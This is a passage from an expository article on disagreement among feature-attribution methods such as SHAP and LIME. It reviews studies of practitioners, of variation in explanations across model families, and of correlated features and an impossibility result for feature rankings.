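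On photographs, agreement between methods depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a sign agreement of 0.92. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

### What practitioners did about it

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry. For each pair of methods, the researchers chose the COMPAS defendant for whom the two rankings correlated best. Even so, participants answered 68% of the time that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

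When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. The most common reasons they gave were that a method had better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33%) and that its explanation matched their intuition (32%). Neither is a test of faithfulness, and matching intuition is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

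The paper's headline figure is that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary rules or offered no way to resolve disagreements. That figure comes from the 14 participants who said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five didn't know what to do, and two would measure faithfulness. Those two could still get conflicting answers, because faithfulness tests can rank the same explanations differently.

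### Later studies, and what agreement is worth

Methods still disagree in recent work. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), which ranks the columns of databases, found that most methods agreed closely when the model predicted a number but much less when it predicted a class. *XALIGN* (2026) found that TreeSHAP (an exact version of SHAP for decision trees), KernelSHAP and LIME sometimes gave opposite signs to the same range of a feature's values.

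Even a single method can give different explanations of the same prediction. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a confident adverse credit prediction for which a second run on the same model and input highlighted different factors. Random sampling by the estimator can cause such differences, but it probably doesn't explain the 2022 results, because Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilized.

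*GRANITE* (2026) traces the remaining disagreement to how a method represents absent features and how it shares out the effect of an interaction. The first choice matters even in a model without interactions. Suppose a model's score is $x_1$, and $x_2$ always has the same value as $x_1$ in the data. A Shapley value that replaces absent features independently gives all the credit to $x_1$, while one that averages over realistic inputs gives each feature half. As Sarpong and Commey point out, the two versions agree only when the features are independent, and asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers.

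*XALIGN* treats agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. Agreement is a reasonable check for sampling error or a bad approximation, but methods can agree perfectly and still mislead. In the three-feature example, four methods compute the same contribution to A for each feature, so they agree completely on all six measures. Yet all four overrate feature 1, which reduced A's lead over B.

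Agreement between explanation methods is even weaker evidence if the model was trained to produce it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to control how much the methods disagree during training. This may make the model easier to explain, but the methods then agree partly because of the training.

### One method, several models

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, kept the attribution method mostly fixed and varied the model. The main experiment trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on each of 24 tabular datasets, then compared the SHAP values of each pair of models on test inputs where all five gave the same label. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the two models' SHAP values had a rank correlation below 0.5. The paper calls this share the "lottery rate". The average correlation was 0.676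 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

A second experiment, on 20 datasets, gave every model the same training and test data. Two models trained with XGBoost, a program for building tree ensembles, agreed perfectly despite using different random seeds, with a correlation of 1.000 and a lottery rate of 0%. Between XGBoost and logistic regression, the average correlation was 0.369 and the lottery rate was 61.9%. Thackshanaramana concludes that the entire gap comes from the difference in model family.

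The perfect agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. With its default settings, XGBoost uses every row and every feature for each tree, so a new seed has practically nothing to randomize. The two models were probably copies of each other. In the main experiment, XGBoost's average correlation was 0.734 with LightGBM, a similar program, and 0.612 with a random forest. A third experiment added neural networks:

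| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Lottery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |

Model family clearly matters, but two neural networks disagreed almost as often as a linear model and a tree model did. Thackshanaramana calls this a limitation of the account and suspects that networks with different random starts converge to different solutions.

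Some of the gap may also come from the explanation software. The main experiment used TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, so every comparison between those families also compared two programs. KernelSHAP varied little when repeated on one model, so sampling error is an unlikely cause, but the programs may have represented absent features differently. In a check on five datasets with LIME, the difference between agreement among tree models and agreement between tree and linear models was 0.078, versus 0.261 for SHAP in the main experiment. But LIME fits a linear model in every case, which by itself makes the families look more alike.

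The study covers two-class problems on tabular data, apart from a small trial on handwritten digits, and relies almost entirely on SHAP. Explaining the score gap would not remove this kind of disagreement, because a two-class model's single score is already the gap between the two classes.

### When both explanations are right

On COMPAS, the lottery rate was 39.7%. For defendants whom both models labelled high-risk, XGBoost's main factor was prior convictions and logistic regression's was age. These explanations don't contradict each other, because they describe different models.

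Models can give the same label but different scores. A defendant with a probability of 0.51 and one with 0.99 both get the label "high-risk". The five models in the main experiment all agreed on only 68.3% of test inputs. Exact Shapley values depend only on a model's scores, the baseline data and the rule for absent features, so if two models have different exact values under the same baseline data and rule, they must score some inputs differently. People can also deliberately alter a model so that its explanations change while its predictions stay almost the same.

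This disagreement can change what an audit flags. On an income dataset, XGBoost's top features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. Thackshanaramana notes that an audit based on the logistic regression's explanation would flag sex, while one based on XGBoost's would not. If a company uses the logistic regression, the auditor should flag sex, regardless of which features another model would have relied on.

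Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the correlations between several models' explanations of the same input and treating an average below 0.5 as a warning. When the average was below 0.5, the explanation agreed with an additional model's explanation 34.1% of the time, compared with 89.2% when it was above 0.7. The thresholds come from the same datasets as these results, so they may not work as well on others. The average also measures only how similar the models' explanations are, so it doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful to the model in use.

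Other studies also find that attributions vary between models, but how much depends on the method. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), LIME ranked the same feature first for all 27 models of wine quality, on every test input, although the models came from two families. SHAP's top feature differed in roughly a tenth of comparisons. LIME's simple linear fits may have hidden real differences between the models. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) reports average agreement among similarly accurate models of 0.32 for one kind of model and 0.07 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that differences between models generally caused more of the disagreement on small datasets, while the randomness of SHAP's estimates caused more on large ones.

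*Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) attributes some of the variation between models to labels that no single feature dominates. For these labels, different families of classifier rely on different subsets of features that work about equally well.

### Correlated features and the demand for one ranking

Correlated features make such substitutions easy. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have the same value in the data, and compare two models:

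$$f(x) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad f'(x) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$$

The two models give the same score to every input in the data. For the input $(1, 1)$ and a baseline of zeros, the contributions are 0.9 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.1 and 0.9 in the second. Each list is faithful to its model, since changing $x_1$ alone to 0 lowers the first model's score by 0.9 and the second's by only 0.1.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. Their ranking is of global importances, such as each feature's average absolute SHAP value over a dataset, so it has no signs and doesn't concern a single input. The three terms have special meanings:

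- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's importance for $j$ is higher. This takes the importances as given, and doesn't ask whether they describe the model correctly.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties. This has nothing to do with contributions adding up to a score.

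The proof assumes that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, some model gives $j$ higher importance and another gives $k$ higher importance. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is stable, it must do so for both models. But to be faithful to the second model, it must put $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts $k$ above $j$ instead, the same contradiction arises with the first model.

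The result depends on requiring one ranking for many models. Without that requirement, each model's features can be ordered by its own importances, which gives a faithful and, barring exact ties, complete ranking. The proof doesn't use correlation. Any two models that order two features differently are enough, even if the features are independent and one model is much less accurate. Correlation matters because it makes equally good models with opposite orders likely to exist. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is more troubling for someone explaining a single model, since it concerns what the contributions can reveal about that model.

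Caraker and colleagues explain how opposite orders arise in boosting, which builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. If the first tree splits on $x_1$, it uses up much of the signal that $x_1$ shares with $x_2$, so later trees gain less from splitting on $x_2$. Another run may start with $x_2$ and favor it instead. At a correlation of 0.9, their formula predicts that the first feature will get 5.26 times as many splits as the others in its group. In their experiments, the first feature did get more splits, but only 1.30 to 2.49 times as many, depending on the depth of the trees.

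They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and attribute this to randomness in training, such as row sampling. XGBoost's default settings include no such randomness, so their result is consistent with the perfect agreement between reseeded XGBoost models.

Their remedy is to train perhaps 25 models and average the importances, which gives interchangeable features nearly equal importance. For the two models above, the average is 0.5 for each feature. This fairly summarizes what models of this kind tend to rely on, but it is wrong about both models, since changing $x_1$ alone lowers the score by 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that summarizing such models and explaining a particular one are separate goals. For debugging a model in use, they recommend reporting that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

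They are less careful with the example of a lender whose model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Across retrained models, either feature might come first about half the time, so they call a report that cites income as the main reason for a refusal a coin flip. But one particular model refused the applicant, and if that model relied on income, income is the right reason to give, even if a retrained model would have relied on the debt ratio. Chance affected which model the lender ended up using, and an accurate attribution can only describe that model.
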